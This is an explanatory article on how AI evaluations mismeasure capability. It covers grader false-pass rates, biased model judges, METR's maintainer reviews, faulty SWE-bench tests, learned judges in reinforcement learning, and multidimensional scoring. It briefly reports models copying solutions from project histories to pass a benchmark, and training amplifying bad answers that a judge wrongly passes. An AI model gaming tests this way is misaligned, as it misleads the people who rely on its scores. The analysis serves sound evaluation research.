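Suppose a model solves 40 of 100 tasks, and its grader has a false-pass rate of 20% and a false-failure rate of 5%. The grader passes 38 of the 40 correct answers and 12 of the 60 wrong ones, so the measured rate is 50%. The table shows how the same grader changes the measured rate for models with other true rates.

| True rate | Correct answers passed, per 100 tasks | Wrong answers passed, per 100 tasks | Measured rate |
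|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 4.75 | 19 | 23.75% |
| 40% | 38 | 12 | 50% |
| 80% | 76 | 4 | 80% |
| 100% | 95 | 0 | 95% |

The grader overstates the scores of weak models and gives a perfect model less than a perfect score. It also shrinks every difference between models by a quarter, so a true gap of 40 points becomes 30. False passes matter most on hard tasks, because models give more wrong answers there. For the model with a true success rate of 5%, four in five passes are for wrong answers.

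An evaluator who knows both error rates can recover the true rate:

t = (measured rate − p) / (1 − p − f)

In the example, this gives (0.50 − 0.20) / 0.75 = 0.40. But the correction works only if the error rates are the same for every model. *Variation in Verification* (Zhou, Xu and colleagues, 2025) found that language models acting as judges were worse at spotting the mistakes of stronger models. Suppose a new model also solves 40% of tasks, but its mistakes are more convincing and 35% of them pass. Its measured rate would be 59%, nine points higher than the old model's, even though both solve the same share of tasks.

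### How each kind of grader errs

#### Reference answers

The simplest grader compares the model's answer with a stored one. It marks correct answers as wrong when they have an unexpected form, as with the "96.12" in CORE-Bench. Zhou and colleagues reduced these errors by adding a model judge to a program that compares mathematical answers. Some problems have several correct answers, so Lu and colleagues checked Sudoku grids against the rules instead of one stored solution.

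Grading against reference answers also allows false passes, since a model can guess correctly on a multiple-choice question or reach the right number through wrong reasoning. Passing the second kind of answer is a mistake if the test is meant for mathematicians who need a proof, but not if it is meant for people who need only the number.

#### Software tests

Software tests can miss faults that their writer did not anticipate, or require details that the task did not specify. *Position* (Gorinova, Shaposhnikov and colleagues, 2026) cites an analysis of SWE-bench repairs that had counted as successful. Of these, 7.8% failed tests written by the projects' developers, and 29.6% behaved differently from the human repair. A repair can differ from the human one and still be correct, so the second figure is not an error rate. Gorinova and colleagues, who work at the software company Tessl, recommend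 tests that accept any solution with the required behavior.

#### Rubrics

A rubric is a list of qualities that the grader scores separately, and it cannot catch a problem that is not on the list. The result also depends on how the grader combines the scores. In Hard2Verify, more than half of the steps in Claude Sonnet 4's proofs were correct, but only 4 of its 72 proofs were correct throughout. The same expert judgments give a score of over 50% or under 6%, depending on whether the evaluator counts steps or whole proofs.

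#### Model judges

Pandit and colleagues tested 29 models as judges on their expert-graded steps and found that the weak ones accepted nearly every step. The published averages imply that GPT-4.1 accepted about 98% of the correct steps and 86% of the faulty ones. If a judge accepted whole answers at these rates, a model that answered 40% of questions correctly would score 91%, and one that answered 60% correctly would score 93%. GPT-5 was a much better judge, classifying more than three quarters of each kind of step correctly.

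In one case, Gemini 2.5 Pro made a general claim but proved it for only one input. The judge, an open-weight model called Seed-OSS-36B, accepted the step without mentioning the gap.

Giving a judge more time to reason improved its accuracy. Taking a majority vote among up to 16 quick judgments hardly helped, probably because the judge tended to miss the same errors each time. Pandit and colleagues suggest another explanation, that checking a proof requires following it step by step, and many quick judgments can't replace that.

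Judges are also biased towards answers like their own. Lu and colleagues found that a judge was more likely to accept a wrong answer if it came from the same model or model family, such as Qwen3. When the judge and the answering model came from different families, the judge accepted more wrong answers if the two models' solutions were more alike. Using one company's model to grade all its competitors could therefore give that company's models an advantage.

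#### Human experts

Experts can judge qualities that are hard to put into a test or a rubric, but they are slow, expensive and sometimes inconsistent. METR's comparisons of expert grading with software tests show that the choice between them can have a large effect on the score.

### METR's comparisons of tests and human review

METR's *Research Update* (August 2025) compared algorithmic grading, in which a program scores the work, with holistic grading, in which a person judges whether the whole result would be usable. METR gave Claude 3.7 Sonnet, in a basic harness, 18 tasks from two large open-source projects, stdlib-js and hypothesis. The tasks had taken the projects' maintainers (the people who look after the code) 1.3 hours each on average. METR scored the model's work with the maintainers' own tests, which the model could not see.

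The model passed the tests in 38% of runs, with a margin of error of 19 percentage points. METR's staff then reviewed 15 of its patches (proposed changes to the code), leaving out runs in which the model had found the human solution online. None of the 15 was ready to merge into the project, though four had passed every test. The table shows how many patches had each problem.

| Problem | Patches that failed the tests (11) | Patches that passed the tests (4) |
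|---|---|---|
| Core function missing or wrong | 100% | 25% |
| Too few tests written | 91% | 100% |
| Missing or poor documentation | 89% | 75% |
| Formatting or typing errors | 73% | 75% |
| Other problems with code quality | 64% | 50% |

Passing the tests still usually meant that the core function worked. METR estimated that a person would need 26 minutes on average to finish a patch that had passed, about a third of the time the whole task had taken the maintainers. But patches that passed were about as likely as those that failed to have most other kinds of problem.

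Four passing patches are too few to show how rarely a passing patch is usable. Even if half of all passing patches were ready to merge, there would be a 6% chance that none of the four was. The reviewers were not the projects' maintainers, and both software projects have stricter standards than most.

#### The maintainers' review

In March 2026, METR published a larger comparison with real maintainers. Four maintainers from three projects (scikit-learn, Sphinx and pytest) reviewed 296 patches that five models had written for 95 SWE-bench Verified problems. The newest of the models was Claude Sonnet 4.5. The maintainers did not know whether a person or a model had written a patch. METR told them to ignore missing tests, because the models had not been asked to write any.

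The maintainers also reviewed 47 human patches that the projects had merged, and approved only 68% of them. However, they rated about 85% of the 47 as at least 80% of the way to being ready, so much of the disagreement seems to be about finishing touches.

METR adjusted each model's score by dividing its approval rate by the human approval rate of 68%. If maintainers approved 34% of a model's patches, its adjusted score was 50%. After this adjustment, scores from the automated tests were on average 24.2 percentage points higher than scores from the maintainers, compared with 34.9 points before. METR concludes that maintainers would reject roughly half of the patches that pass the tests, even allowing for inconsistency in their decisions.

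Some rejected patches only had poor style or ignored the project's conventions, but others broke unrelated code or failed to fix the reported problem. The automated tests do not measure code quality, which was substantially worse for GPT-5 than for Anthropic's models.

The adjustment is only approximate. Because it relies on only 47 human patches, the true human approval rate could plausibly be from about 55% to 81%, so an adjusted score of 50% could be as low as 42% or as high as 62%. Dividing by the human rate also assumes that maintainers reject good patches equally often whether a person or a model wrote them. Maintainers may have recognized some of the old human patches, which would make the human rate too high and the models' adjusted scores too low. But these problems are unlikely to account for the whole gap, which appeared in all three projects.

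The maintainers' scores also rose more slowly than the test scores, by 9.6 points a year. This difference is weak evidence that usable work is improving more slowly than test scores, because its standard error was 5.5 points. When METR included only models that were the best available at their release, the difference fell to 4.1 points, with a standard error of 12.1.

METR does not claim that the models could not write acceptable patches. Each model had one attempt, whereas human developers usually revise their work after a review. Better instructions might have prevented many of the style problems. Like an ordinary SWE-bench score, the results describe what the models did without feedback.

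The March results look better than the August results, in which no patch was acceptable, but the March tasks were much smaller. The human patches changed about 17 lines of code on average in March and more than 500 in August. The instruction to ignore missing tests cannot explain the difference, because every patch in the August review had at least three of the five problems.

Data from everyday use are consistent with METR's findings. Gorinova and colleagues cite a study of 456,000 patches by AI agents, in which acceptance rates ranged from 35% to 64%, while the best SWE-bench Verified scores were above 70%. The figures are not directly comparable, because the real patches covered many other kinds of work and people may have asked for changes before accepting them.

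### Tests that reject correct repairs

Software tests can also make models look worse than they are. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports an audit of 138 of the benchmark's 500 problems, the ones that OpenAI's o3 model did not solve consistently in 64 attempts. At least six software engineers reviewed each problem, and another team checked any fault they reported.

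The reviewers found serious faults in 59.4% of the 138 problems:

- In 35.5%, the tests required a particular implementation. One problem asked for a program to read type information in Python code, but the tests looked for a function called "get_annotation", a name the task description never mentioned. A correct repair with another function name would fail.
- In 18.8%, the tests checked for work that the description did not request. One description covered a single fault in a mathematical function, while the tests came from a human patch that had fixed three.
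- Another 5.1% had various other faults.

The 59.4% figure applies only to the problems OpenAI checked, which it chose because a strong model often failed them. The faulty problems it found make up about 82 of the benchmark's 500, or 16.4%. If no model could solve those without inside knowledge, the highest possible score without it would be 83.6%. The best published score was 80.9% when OpenAI wrote its report, so the benchmark would have had almost no room left to measure improvement.

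METR found far fewer false failures. Its maintainers reviewed patches that had failed the tests on 27 problems, and the tests had rejected a patch worth merging on only one of them. The two findings can both be right, because METR did not select the hardest problems, and a patch that fails an unfair test may have other faults that would lead a maintainer to reject it. The sample was also small. If tests rejected good patches on 15% of problems, a sample of 27 would still contain one case or none about 7% of the time.

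The audit also found signs that some of the problems were in the models' training data. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI considered almost impossible, and models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google could reproduce some of the original repairs or problem descriptions. This exposure helps a model more when the tests are unfair, because a model that has memorized the human repair can also supply the function names that the tests require.

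#### The replacement benchmark

OpenAI recommended SWE-bench Pro as a replacement, but withdrew the recommendation after another audit. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* reports that an initial filter flagged 286 of the 731 public tasks for review. AI agents supervised by a researcher judged 27.4% of all the tasks to be broken, while panels of five software engineers put the figure at 34.1%. The reviewers found overly strict tests, unclear descriptions, and tests that let incomplete repairs pass. The engineers considered the last of these the main fault in 9.4% of tasks, and the agents in 4.1%.

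The best score on these 731 tasks was 80.3%. By the agents' lower estimate of broken tasks, 72.6% were sound, so the best model must have passed some tasks counted as broken, equal to at least 7.7% of the benchmark. Tests that let incomplete repairs pass can explain only part of this. The model may also have guessed or remembered unstated details, or the reviewers may have been too strict about some tasks. The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* adds that Artificial Analysis, a company that compares AI models, had already dropped the benchmark after finding that some models copied solutions from the projects' records of past changes.

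### Whether checking is easier than solving

A grader does not need to be as capable as the model it grades if checking an answer is easier than finding one. In Sudoku, for example, finding a solution can mean trying a huge number of combinations, but checking one takes a single pass through the rows, columns and boxes.

To measure how useful checking is, Lu and colleagues had 37 models solve problems from nine benchmarks and judge each other's answers. They calculated the improvement if a system kept generating answers until the judge accepted one:

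Verifier gain = share of accepted answers that are correct − share of all answers that are correct

The earlier grader accepted 50 answers, of which 38 (76%) were correct. Of all the answers, 40% were correct, so the gain is 36 points. A grader that accepts everything has a gain of zero.

Gains from a separate check were larger in mathematics and logic puzzles than in science questions and general knowledge. Judges from a different family than the solver usually helped most, and models gained least from judging their own answers. This may be partly because some models already check their work while solving a problem. Qwen3 models used phrases such as "let me check" in 96% of their answers, compared with 1–2% for Llama 3 and Qwen2.5. A small gain therefore does not prove that the answers are hard to check.

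A good judge can also change how models compare. Zhou and colleagues found that when GPT-4o filtered the answers of two Gemma 2 models, the performance gap between the smaller and larger models shrank by 75.7%. A score obtained this way measures the solver and judge together.

#### Checking proofs

Pandit and colleagues asked whether checking is also easier than writing for olympiad-level proofs. They had GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4 each judge every step of its own proofs. On most problems, a model judged more of the steps correctly than it had written correctly. The researchers take this as a hopeful sign that a judge may not need to be as powerful as the model it checks.

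However, a judge can match the model's solving rate by accepting every step without checking it. If 58 of 100 steps are correct, such a judge agrees with the experts on 58. If it instead rejects ten of the 42 faulty steps, its agreement rises to 68%, although it still misses 32 errors. The comparison shows that the models caught some of their own mistakes, but not that they could check a proof reliably.

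A model's ability to solve problems also seems to affect how well it checks answers. In Hard2Verify, the best judges were generally the models that were best at difficult mathematics. Zhou and colleagues found that better solvers were steadily better judges on problems of medium difficulty, but that extra solving ability made little difference on easy problems.

#### Checking facts

Checking the answer to a factual question is often not much easier than answering it. To check from memory whether a battle took place in 1571, a model needs much the same knowledge as it needs to give the date. Lu and colleagues use this to explain the small gains on knowledge questions.

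In *The Future of Facts*, Davidson, Surina and Gulcehre (2026) found that recognizing a fact can be easier than recalling it. They trained eight open-weight models on invented facts, such as the cure for a fictional disease. The models learned to say whether a proposed cure was right before they could name the cure. After further training on unrelated facts, their ability to name the cure declined faster than their ability to recognize it.

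The researchers saw a similar pattern in GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3 Flash with share prices, basketball scores and lottery numbers. For facts with very little coverage, the models could neither recall nor recognize the answer. With somewhat more coverage they could recognize it but not recall it, and with the most coverage they could do both.

These results are compatible with those of Lu and colleagues, because the difficulty of a check depends on which wrong answers need to be rejected. Almost any model can reject "Banana" as the capital of France, but when a judge filters another model's answers, most of the mistakes are plausible. Partial knowledge may be enough to reject an absurd answer but not a plausible one.

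When Davidson and colleagues trained the models on a new answer to an old question, the models gave the new one but accepted both the old and the new as correct. A judge working from memory could therefore accept an answer that is years out of date. With a current reference answer, the judge only has to compare two texts, which requires much less knowledge of the subject.

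## From checkable tasks to tasks that need judgment

A judgment task, such as choosing a research direction, has no quick, agreed way to check success. Grading these tasks is slow and uncertain, so most evidence of progress comes from tasks that a program can score. It is unclear whether models are improving as quickly at judgment tasks. They could be worse at these tasks but improve at the same rate, so their performance would lag by some months. Or they could improve more slowly, and the gap would keep growing.

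### Why progress might not carry over

Developers train models partly by reinforcement learning. The model attempts a task many times, a grader gives each attempt a reward, and training makes the model more likely to produce attempts like those that earned high rewards. One common method subtracts the average reward for the task from each attempt's reward. If two of eight attempts at a programming task pass the tests, the average reward is 0.25. The two successful attempts then count as +0.75 and the other six as −0.25.

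Reinforcement learning works best when a computer can calculate the reward quickly. One machine can run a ten-minute set of software tests more than 52,000 times in a year. A choice of research project may take a year to produce one result, and that result could owe as much to luck as to good judgment. Newsroom America reports that reinforcement learning has driven gains in coding and mathematics but is harder to apply where success is ill-defined or slow to confirm.

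Epoch AI found that progress had sped up on three measures, all concentrated in programming and mathematics, but cautioned that it may not have sped up as much on tasks that are harder to verify. It found no acceleration on WeirdML V2, in which models write programs for unusual machine learning problems without external tools. A program scores these tasks too, so progress may not speed up even on quickly checked tasks if developers don't train models on that kind of work. However, Epoch AI had only about a year of data from before reasoning models, which makes a change in speed hard to detect.

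Some easily checked tasks are hard for other reasons. METR found that time horizons for visual computer use were 40 to 100 times shorter than those for software tasks, partly because models have poor visual perception. It estimated Claude Sonnet 4.5's time horizon for making coffee in the real world at about two minutes, even though success is easy to check.

### Why it might carry over

Checkable tasks and tasks that need judgment require many of the same skills. A model finding the cause of a software fault has to form hypotheses, rule some out and notice when a result contradicts an assumption. A researcher choosing an experiment has to do the same. Training a model on software tasks could therefore improve its research judgment even if no one rewards it for that directly.

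Developers can also use a learned judge, a model trained to predict how experts would rate an answer. Its value for training depends on how well it separates good answers from bad ones. If the judge gives a reward of 1 to answers it accepts and 0 to the rest, its false-failure rate f and false-pass rate p determine how much more a good answer earns on average:

Reward difference = (1 − f) − p

A perfect judge accepts all correct work and no faulty work, so the difference between its two acceptance rates is 1. With a false-failure rate of 5% and a false-pass rate of 20%, the difference is 0.75. GPT-4.1, which accepted about 98% of correct proof steps and 86% of faulty ones in Hard2Verify, would give a difference of only 0.12. Training can still work with a weak reward, but it needs many more attempts to average out the judge's mistakes.

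A larger problem is that the judge's mistakes are systematic. If it reliably passes a certain kind of bad answer, training makes that kind of answer more common, and the false-pass rate rises. A learned judge therefore extends reinforcement learning to judgment tasks only to the extent that it can tell good answers from bad ones.

### METR's judgment tasks

METR's November 2026 report, by Kinniment and colleagues, covered two tasks that test judgment directly. In one, models designed new AI evaluations, and METR's researchers scored the designs. In the other, models scored philosophical arguments.

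According to Newsroom America, METR's staff did not consider any of the AI-designed evaluations useful. Yet the same article reports that newer models such as Claude Opus 5.5 performed "borderline above the bar" on this task, compared with "clearly below the bar" a year earlier. Both statements can be true, because the researchers may have found a design acceptable without wanting to use it.

The strength of this evidence depends on how many designs METR reviewed, which the article does not give. If METR reviewed ten, even a true success rate of 26% would leave a 5% chance that none were useful. If it reviewed 100, a true success rate of 3% would leave the same chance.

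Counting useful designs can also hide steady progress. Suppose the quality of a model's designs follows a bell curve, and the average rises by one standard deviation a year. When the average is three standard deviations below what METR would use, about 0.1% of designs are useful. A year later the share is about 2%, then 16%, then 50%. Someone who reviewed 20 designs a year would probably see no useful ones in the first two years, even though the models were improving as fast then as they did later. Ratings on a scale would show this improvement, so they are worth publishing along with the number of useful designs.

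On the philosophical arguments, the models fell short of human performance. Tasks like this have no answer key, so raters are usually judged by how often they agree with other experts. If two philosophers pick the same argument as the better one 75% of the time, a model that agrees with them 70% of the time is close to human level, though 70% would be a poor score in arithmetic. The size of the models' shortfall is therefore hard to interpret without knowing how often people agree with each other.

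This result also matters for learned judges, because a model that is worse than people at scoring arguments would pass its errors on to any model it helped to train. Philosophy may be unusually hard to judge, though, and a judge of experimental designs could be more reliable.

Matt Putz of METR expects trends on hard-to-verify tasks to remain difficult to establish. The computer scientist Sayash Kapoor was not surprised that models fell short on open-ended tasks. He welcomed the more creative evaluations but said much more work was needed.

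### Success rates on research inside OpenAI

Company records show how well agents do on tasks that people needed done. In September 2026, OpenAI announced that it had an automated "research intern", which it defined as a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. In October, the estimated success rate on tasks of four to eight hours was only 35%. These findings are compatible because a system can complete some tasks that take days and still fail most tasks that take four to eight hours.

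OpenAI also published success rates for different kinds of work. TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks* gives figures for broad categories such as communication and analysis. More detailed breakdowns appear in Infobae's *OpenAI reveló que sus agentes de inteligencia artificial ya completan casi la mitad de las tareas de investigación* (2026) and in a Russian article, *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026).

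| Kind of work | Estimated success |
|---|---|
| Monitoring training runs | 79% |
| Answering technical questions | 72% |
| Communication | 69% |
| Analysis | 58% |
| Building research infrastructure | 43% |
| Launching training runs | 35% |
| Building environments to train and evaluate models | 29% |
| Writing code to run models and serve them to users | 25% |

In the table, agents succeeded on 69% of communication tasks but only a quarter of serving-code tasks. A program can check whether serving code runs and how fast it is, while the quality of a written summary is much harder to check. If verifiability were the main cause of success, the agents should have done best on code and worst on communication, which is nearly the opposite of these results.

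There are several possible reasons. Communication tasks may be shorter, and the standard for a good summary may be lower than for code that millions of users depend on. Serving code also has to fit a large private system that models can't learn about from public sources. The table therefore can't isolate the effect of verifiability, but it is evidence against the idea that agents succeed at checkable work and fail at everything else.

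OpenAI warns that some of the improvement since March may come from changes in which tasks researchers delegate. If half of the delegated tasks were monitoring and half were serving code, the average success rate would be 52% at the rates in the table. If researchers then learned to delegate mostly monitoring, and it became 80% of the tasks, the average would rise to 68% with no change in the model. Changes in delegation could also hide some of the improvement, because researchers who trust their agents more may give them harder work.

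#### Who had the ideas

OpenAI also asked its researchers where the main ideas behind recent models came from. They credited people with all the main ideas behind GPT-6 Astra, released in September. For GPT-6.2 Astra, released in November, researchers working on pre-training (the first and largest stage of training) said they had developed some ideas in conversation with Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. Infobae reports that one of them said the main idea was his own but only began to work well after Codex suggested a change. Researchers working on later training and on safety monitoring still credited people with every idea they named.

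These recollections come from people who have a personal interest in getting credit, and it is hard to tell afterwards who contributed what to a long conversation. Still, the researchers gave similar accounts of the agents' weaknesses, saying that agents lacked "research taste" and produced sloppy work that needed close review. TechRadar adds that work that looks finished can contain mistakes that take people considerable effort to correct. One researcher believed he was better than the agents at telling which ideas deserved attention, but had no confidence that this would last.

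The agents can be useful despite their weak judgment. In an internal survey, 27 of 28 researchers preferred working with the latest internal model to working with a mid-career human engineer and a model from 2024. An agent that fails often can be worth having if it is fast and its failures are easy to spot.

### Naam's comparison with the benchmark trend

Naam uses data from OpenAI and Google to argue that benchmarks badly overstate what agents can do in real work. Google DeepMind published its chart of success by task length with the release of its Gemini Argon model. The chart covers only one period, so it doesn't show how success has changed over time.

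The 80% horizons predicted from METR's graph are 33 times longer than the one reported for OpenAI (about 16 minutes) and 41 times longer than the one reported for Google (about nine minutes). The predictions use the rule that the 80% horizon doubles with every five-point increase on Epoch AI's capability index.

That rule could fail for models beyond the range METR has tested, but most of the gap remains without it. The longest 80% horizon on the METR chart that Naam uses is about four hours, for Claude Mythos Preview. That is 15 times OpenAI's figure and about 27 times Google's. These ratios probably understate the gap, since the companies' newer models would likely have longer horizons on METR's tasks.

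The importance of the 33-fold gap depends on whether it stays constant. The gap is about five doublings, so if horizons on both benchmark and company tasks doubled every 3.6 months, as METR reports for its newest suite, the company figure would reach the current benchmark prediction in about 18 months. Naam accepts that exponential growth quickly makes up for such differences, but argues that the gap is widening. OpenAI's figures only partly support him. The earlier rough calculation from success rates at two task lengths suggests that the 50% horizon on OpenAI's internal tasks doubled about every five months, not much slower than the benchmark, while the 80% horizon barely changed.

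The first responses to Naam have focused more on what his chart means than on whether it is right. In *The Frontier Is Much More Jagged Than You Think*, Hanania uses the chart to answer a critic who cited exponential growth on METR's time horizons, Epoch AI's index and RE-Bench. These three measures are weaker evidence together than they seem, because RE-Bench supplies some of METR's tasks and all three rely mainly on automatic scoring. They cannot measure how quickly models are improving at work that a program cannot score. Hanania's article adds no new data on real tasks, so it does not independently confirm Naam's figures.

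METR gives another reason to be cautious about converting real work into horizons. OpenAI found no correlation between a job's price and a model's success rate on SWE-Lancer, a benchmark of paid freelance software jobs. Price should be a reasonable guide to the hours a job takes, so hours may also predict success poorly on real jobs. If they do, a company's "80% horizon" depends heavily on which jobs are in its records.

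### Explanations for the gap

Weaker judgment is the most direct explanation for these results. It fits METR's tasks, the opinions of OpenAI's staff, and the NanoGPT speedrun. The speedrun's maintainer found many of the agents' ideas unoriginal, although The Decoder reports that he praised one clever optimization by GPT-5.5. However, Naam's gap could be large even if models had excellent judgment.

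**Missing background knowledge** affects people as well as models. If the companies estimated task length from the speed of their own staff, the 5- to 18-fold difference between METR's contractors and the maintainers could by itself explain the 15-fold gap at OpenAI, but not the 27-fold gap at Google. Missing background knowledge would also help explain the poor results on serving code, since a newcomer would struggle with that code too.

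**Unclear instructions** are common at work. Lee points out that people sometimes don't know what needs doing, and that goals can change during a project. A colleague can ask what a request means, but an agent working alone often has to guess. Naam has already adjusted OpenAI's figure for ambiguous or impossible tasks, and he says the uncertainty in this adjustment does not change his overall conclusions. If the adjustment is roughly right, unclear instructions are less likely to explain most of the gap.

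Stricter grading shortens an 80% horizon much more than a 50% horizon. Suppose experts reject 15% of the work that passes a benchmark's tests, regardless of task length. For 80% of all attempts to satisfy the experts, 94.1% (0.80 / 0.85) have to pass the tests. In METR's formula, the 80% horizon is ln 4 / b doublings shorter than the 50% horizon. A 94.1% pass rate means odds of 16 to 1 instead of 4 to 1, which doubles the distance from the tests' 50% horizon to ln 16 / b. With the illustrative slope of b = 0.6, stricter grading makes the 80% horizon about five times shorter and the 50% horizon about 1.5 times shorter.

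If experts rejected half of the passing work at every length, as METR's maintainers roughly did with software repairs, the success rate could never exceed 50%, so there would be no 80% horizon. If the two effects multiply, a fivefold effect from grading and a 5- to 18-fold effect from background knowledge would together shorten the horizon by a factor of 25 to 90, a range that includes both of Naam's ratios. The calculation relies on an invented rejection rate, but it makes his comparison weak evidence for poor judgment in particular.

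**Task selection** may make models look better than they are. METR says that, like most benchmark developers, it mostly makes tasks that models cannot do yet but may be able to do in one or two years. This leaves out work that models are unlikely to manage soon, so progress on these tasks is probably faster than it would be on a random sample of people's work. OpenAI's records are also selective, because researchers decide what to delegate. They may keep the hardest decisions for themselves, which would make the agents look better than they would on the whole job.

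### Comparisons that would separate the explanations

Because each explanation predicts a different result, an evaluator could test them by drawing tasks at random from a company's records, including tasks that staff chose not to delegate, and changing one condition at a time.

| Explanation | What to change | Result if the explanation is right |
|---|---|---|
| Missing background knowledge | Give the agent the project's documents and past discussions | The agent improves, and skilled newcomers without the documents also do badly |
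| Unclear instructions | Let the agent ask questions, or have staff rewrite the request | The agent improves with no other help |
| Stricter grading | Have the same experts grade benchmark and company work | The gap shrinks because benchmark scores fall |
| Task selection | Compare the random sample with the delegated tasks alone | The two sets have clearly different success rates |
| Weaker judgment | Give agents and experts the same information and ask them to choose between options | The experts choose better |

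The graders should see human and AI work mixed together without labels, because experts also reject some of each other's work. The human comparison matters for the other conditions too, because if skilled newcomers fail at the same tasks as the agent, the results are little evidence of a weakness specific to AI.

Judgment is the hardest of these to isolate because it normally can't be checked quickly. But a company can test it with past decisions whose results it knows and has not published. For example, it could describe two proposed experiments using only what was known before anyone ran them, then ask the agent and experienced researchers from other teams which one worked better. This still requires research judgment, but the answer is easy to score.

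This would take a fairly large number of decisions. If researchers choose correctly 70% of the time and the agent 60%, the standard error of the difference is about seven points with 100 decisions each, so the ten-point gap could easily be due to chance. With 400 decisions each, it falls to about 3.4 points, which is enough to detect the gap fairly reliably. The decisions also need to include proposals that the company first rejected and later tried. Otherwise, the test covers only ideas that people had already approved, and an agent would get no credit for recognizing a good idea they had overlooked.

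A single round of such tests would measure the gap at only one time. To find out whether judgment is improving as fast as performance on checkable tasks, the evaluator would have to test several generations of models on both kinds of task, with the same instructions, information and graders. The evaluator would also have to substitute new decisions for any that the company had since published, because later models could have learned the results in training.

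## Measuring several dimensions together

Long tasks, long inputs and results that are hard to check often occur together, so an evaluator who varies one of them can mistakenly credit it with the effect of another. The evaluator can instead try to estimate several effects from the same results. This requires a formula with more than one ability per model, because the logistic curve used so far gives each model a single ability and each item a single difficulty.

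### Strengths that offset weaknesses

Psychologists call the extended version a multidimensional item response model. Its most common form adds the abilities together and compares the sum with the item's difficulty:

P = sigmoid(ability 1 + ability 2 − difficulty)

In practice, each ability also has a weight for each item, called a loading, which sets how much that ability counts. Statisticians call this form compensatory, because strength in one ability can make up for weakness in the other. A non-compensatory model gives the item a separate difficulty for each ability and multiplies the results:

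P = sigmoid(ability 1 − difficulty 1) × sigmoid(ability 2 − difficulty 2)

Suppose a model has abilities 3 and −1. If the item's difficulty in the compensatory form is 2, the chance of success is sigmoid(3 − 1 − 2), or 0.50. If its two difficulties in the non-compensatory form are both 1, the chance is sigmoid(3 − 1) × sigmoid(−1 − 1) = 0.88 × 0.12, or about 0.10. The table adds three other models on the same item.

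| Abilities | Compensatory | Non-compensatory |
|---|---|---|
| 3 and −1 | 0.50 | 0.10 |
| 1 and 1 | 0.50 | 0.25 |
| 5 and −1 | 0.88 | 0.12 |
| 3 and 1 | 0.88 | 0.44 |

In the compensatory form, the uneven model does as well as the balanced one and gains equally from a two-point increase in either ability. In the non-compensatory form, raising the strong ability barely helps, because the chance of success cannot exceed 0.12 while the weak ability stays at −1.

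The right form depends on the task. A model can answer a history question by remembering the fact or by working it out from a document, so one ability can replace the other. Finding a mistake in a French contract requires both French and contract law, and knowing the law can't make up for being unable to read the text.

### How ADeLe rates items and models

In *General scales unlock AI evaluation with explanatory and predictive power*, Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues (2026) measure 18 dimensions at once. (This is not the Zhou who studied model judges.) They call their set of items ADeLe, for "annotated demand levels", which are ratings of how much of a given ability an item requires.

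Eleven of the scales cover general abilities, such as verbal comprehension, logical reasoning and knowing the limits of one's own knowledge. Five cover fields of knowledge, from everyday customs to the natural sciences. The other two are Atypicality, how unlikely a model is to have seen the item before, and Volume, how much work the item involves. A separate number, Unguessability, measures how hard it is to get the answer right by chance.

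Each scale runs from 0 to 5+. A story about a girl who looks for her marble where she left it, not knowing that someone has moved it, might rate 4 for understanding other minds and 0 for quantitative reasoning.

To make levels comparable across scales, Zhou and colleagues tie them to the share of people who could solve an item. An item's level is the lowest number l for which at least 95% of groups of 10^l people would include someone with the right answer. (The paper has "highest", which must be a slip, since a larger group can only make a right answer more likely.) Between about 0.3% and 3% of people could solve an item at level 3. The researchers used the rule as a guide when writing the scales and have not yet calibrated it on real people.

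The items come from 63 tasks in 20 benchmarks, nearly all published in 2024. GPT-4o rated each of the 16,108 items on each scale, using a written rubric with three examples per level, which produced 289,944 ratings. To check these ratings, five of the paper's authors rated 50 items per scale and discussed large disagreements. GPT-4o's agreement with the resulting human ratings averaged 0.86 on an index where researchers generally consider values above 0.7 good. This shows that the rubrics are clear enough to apply consistently, although using raters who had not helped develop the method would have been a stronger test.

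#### From ratings to abilities

A model's ability score on a scale is usually about the demand level at which the model succeeds half the time. To estimate ability in logical reasoning, for example, Zhou and colleagues take the items rated 1 for logical reasoning and no higher than 1 on any other scale, and calculate the model's success rate. They do the same at levels 2 to 5 and fit a logistic curve through the five points. The ability score is the area under this curve.

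Llama-3.1-405B, an open-weight model from Meta, answered 62% of the relevant natural science items correctly and has an ability score of 4.3 by this method. If the researchers copied the level-5 items 500 times, its average would fall below 40%, but its ability score would stay the same because its success rate at each level would not change. This is the main advantage over an average score, which depends on the mix of difficulties. The ability score also doesn't change when researchers add other models to the comparison, whereas scores from an ordinary item response model can.

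Results from the 15 models in the study suggest that different kinds of progress improve different abilities. Knowledge depended mostly on model size. Models trained to reason at length did better on logical and quantitative reasoning, and also on picking out relevant information and understanding other minds. The newest models tested were OpenAI's o1 and small models trained on the output of DeepSeek-R1, so the scores are a poor guide to the abilities of models in late 2026.

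#### Predicting success on new items

If the ratings capture what makes items hard, they should help predict success on items a model has not attempted. The researchers trained a separate predictor for each model using a random forest, which combines many decision trees. They scored each predictor by the chance that it gives a higher probability of success to a randomly chosen item the model solved than to a randomly chosen item the model failed. Guessing scores 0.5, as does a predictor that uses only the model's average accuracy.

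The table shows averages over the 15 models, giving more weight to the more accurate ones. The lower two rows come from Zhou and colleagues' supplement to the paper.

| Ratings the predictor used | Familiar tasks | New tasks | New benchmarks |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 18 scales and Unguessability | 0.84 | 0.81 | 0.75 |
| Only Volume, Atypicality and Unguessability | 0.74 | 0.70 | 0.64 |
| All except those three | 0.83 | 0.80 | 0.73 |

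A language model trained on the full text of the questions predicted about as well as the predictor based on ratings on familiar tasks, but its score fell to 0.79 on new tasks and it did much worse on new benchmarks. The ratings therefore seem to capture something general about difficulty. The ratings predictor also took four seconds on a laptop chip, compared with about 300 hours on a graphics processor for the language model. However, on a new benchmark it puts one in four pairs in the wrong order, which is too unreliable for deciding whether to trust a model with one important question.

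The supplement also tests a simpler formula, which gives a hint about whether strength in one ability can make up for weakness in another. The formula calculates sigmoid(ability − demand) for each scale and averages the results. An ordinary average allows this kind of offsetting, while low values pull a geometric average down more. For results of 0.88 and 0.12, the ordinary average is 0.50 and the geometric average is 0.32. An intermediate type of average predicted best, scoring 0.76, but the other two each scored 0.74.

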